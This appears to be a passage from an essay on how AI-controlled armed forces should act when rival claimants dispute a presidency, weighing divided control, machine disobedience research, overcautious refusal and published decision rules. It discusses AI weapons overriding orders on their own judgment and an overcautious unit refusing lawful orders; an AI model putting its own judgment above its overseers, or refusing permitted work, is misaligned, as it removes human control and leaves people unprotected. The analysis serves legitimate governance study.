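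Forethought would also divide control of the weapons. Different officers could each control a small group of them, or large groups could need several people's approval, possibly with a court able to veto unlawful orders. Divided control makes it harder for one person to stage a coup. In a disputed succession, however, separate groups of machines under officers with different loyalties could become two armies. Requiring several approvals makes that less likely but deadlock more likely. In Davidson's version, one company's model controls a robot and another company's model can shut it down. If the two models identified different people as president, the robot might stop, and the country would then have a stand-down rule that no legislature had chosen.

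Forethought asks what an AI should do when authorities disagree about what is legal, but does not choose an answer. Its firmest advice is to find as many difficult cases as possible, including absurd ones, and test models and their written rules on all of them. Davidson says in the interview that there is "no way to not give an answer", because a fully automated army will do something whether or not its designers considered the case. Designers could also make an AI too unwilling to break the law. Davidson accepts that illegal acts have sometimes led to good results, and asks what an AI military should do if California declared independence illegally but with broad public support. Davidson's tentative answer is that the AI should weigh everybody's interests wisely, which would give it as much discretion as any rule in the table.

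### Weapons that refuse orders

Most research on disobedient machines deals with a single person giving the orders. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) starts from guide dogs, which learn to ignore a command to walk into traffic. A machine built this way would have a standing goal, such as keeping its owner safe. It would interpret what the owner wanted, infer how the owner planned to get it, and check that plan against the standing goal. If they conflicted, it would suggest an alternative or override the command. If two rival presidents gave conflicting orders, it would be unclear whose plan to check. But a standing goal, such as not attacking unarmed crowds, would still be useful because it would apply to orders from either president.

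Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that a machine should have to give reasons for refusing and that people should sometimes be able to overrule it. They would let users overrule a refusal based on illegality if they have the authority and accept liability, but not a refusal that protects bystanders from danger. They had in mind robots such as taxis and nurses. In Abidjan, a force built this way would have refused to fire mortars into Abobo even if a user tried to overrule it, but it would have arrested the head of the electoral commission on the orders of anyone who had the right credentials and accepted liability. A president who expected to control the courts if he won would have risked little by accepting it.

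*The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, by Grimal and Pollard, argues for robots that refuse some military orders and compares national standards for disobedience. American soldiers may disobey only clearly unlawful orders, whereas Germany requires orders to respect human dignity and be "of use for service". The German standard might help a unit refuse to serve a claimant's private interests, though each claimant would say that keeping the other out of office was a public service. Grimal and Pollard would also have a robot reject orders that come from human failings such as revenge or self-preservation. Rival presidents both have a strong interest in self-preservation, so a strict version of this test could block almost every order either gave about the other.

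In *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, Holland Michel objects that a commander whose weapon refuses an unlawful attack has not chosen to obey the law. The commander's conduct is "some third thing", neither compliance nor non-compliance. This distinction matters for judging commanders and for deciding whether to trust them with other weapons. But it is a weaker reason to build a weapon that would carry out the attack, since the people under attack are safer if the weapon refuses.

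The more practical worry is that an AI force would refuse orders it should follow. The workshop report by O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues notes that an overcautious weapon might refuse to engage a lawful target, endangering soldiers who depend on it. During a foreign attack, a unit that refused every order from a disputed president could leave a city undefended. Limiting refusals to orders against civilians and political institutions would avoid much of this danger, but the unit might still refuse to attack invaders sheltering among civilians or inside a parliament.

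### Announcing the rule in advance

If everyone knows whom the force will obey, factions are less likely to overestimate their chances, which can make possible a settlement that generals would have prevented by being vague about whom they would obey. But factions will also know which institution they need to take over to control the force.

Before the 2010 election, Côte d'Ivoire had published something close to a named-body rule in its constitution, which made the Constitutional Council's decisions binding on the military. This did not prevent the dispute, because Gbagbo had already put an ally in charge of the Council, and Ouattara had foreign support and, eventually, his own army. The case suggests that a published rule deters a faction only if the faction can neither control the deciding body nor win without the force. But one case cannot show that publishing a rule never works, and nobody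 can count the disputes that clear rules have prevented.

Keeping the rule secret would make the deciding body harder to find, but engineers and officials would still know the rule and could sell or leak it. Each faction could also persuade itself again that the force was on its side.

Another option is to publish the rule but choose the judges only after a dispute begins. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues worry that a single district judge could change how every law-following AI interprets the law. They suggest that a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country should hear such disputes first. A faction that controlled a fifth of the judges would have about a 10 per cent chance of a majority on a random panel of three, and about a 2 per cent chance on a panel of nine. A faction that had spent ten years appointing its own people might control two fifths, which would give it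 a 27 per cent chance on the panel of nine. A faction could also try to rig the draw, so officials would have to hold it where both sides could watch.
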